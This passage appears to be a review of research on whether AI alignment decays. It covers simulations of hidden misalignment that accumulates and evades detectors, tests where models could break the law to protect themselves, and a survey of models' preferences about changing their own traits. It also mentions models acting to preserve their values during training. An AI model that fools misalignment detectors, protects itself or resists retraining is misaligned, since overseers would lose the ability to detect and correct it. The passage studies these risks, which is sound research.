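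Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own rate of drift, and new agents inherited their traits from the current population. Alignment declined with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the population lost about as much between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20. The decline slowed because correction also removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the simulation started with fewer very stable agents, hidden misalignment built up much more before the decline slowed.

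Clymer and colleagues also modelled a system that developers train against a detector of misalignment. Each correction makes the system more aligned, but also makes the detector slightly less likely to respond next time. Over many corrections, the detector becomes unreliable and misalignment can grow. This did not happen when they assumed that fooling the detector would also make the system less capable. One reader infers that even a partial understanding of a model's internal workings could be useful if it led to detectors that a model could evade only by becoming less capable.

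Clymer and colleagues guess that their hypothesis is wrong or harmless. Their essay compares alignment to a warm pot in a cold room, a special arrangement that random changes tend to destroy. But misalignment that stays hidden from every test is also a special arrangement, so random changes might destroy it too. The argument depends on two claims that nobody has tested: that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and that an aligned system can become secretly misaligned without performing worse along the way.

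The evidence on existing models is mostly reassuring. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues trained two models on ordinary instructions, then gave them chances to break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B barely changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. One reader expects a model with damaged fine-tuning to revert towards its pretrained behaviour, which would probably be incoherent rather than secretly hostile.

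The selection step is hard to dispute, since drift that a test misses will stay in place. It is much less clear how often such drift arises and whether developers can improve their tests faster than it accumulates. The experiments by Shao and colleagues support only the idea that safety can decline when nobody selects for it. Ordinary tests detected that decline, so it was not hidden.

### Asking models about changes to themselves

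*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports a survey of 22 models from five companies. The author asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much it would want to become more or less honest, deceptive, intelligent and so on, across 173 traits. All the models opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. The author had also scored each trait for how well it fitted an aligned AI. These scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.73 with those from GPT-5-Mini, but only 0.04 with those from xAI's Grok 4.1. The author argues that models from different companies should have agreed more if capable models naturally wanted to be aligned. One reader replies that xAI may have deliberately trained Grok away from such preferences. The author accepts this, but says a natural tendency toward alignment can't be very strong if a company can overcome it.

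Answers like these are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could change itself. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and a survey answer has no consequences for the model. GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although many people have criticised it for flattering and manipulating users. Some of the agreement came from a preference for pleasant words. Controlling for this preference lowered the correlations for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-Mini to 0.52 and made Grok 4.1's negative. Grok 4.1 also gave both 1 and 5 when asked several times whether it would like to be more scheming. The scoring is also disputable because it counts obedience as aligned and independence as misaligned.

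Behaviour also provides some evidence, since researchers have found that models sometimes act to preserve their existing values during training. A test proposed in the survey would connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would ask models which changes they oppose, then try to train those changes into them. If the answers reflect something stable, the changes a model opposes should be harder to make.
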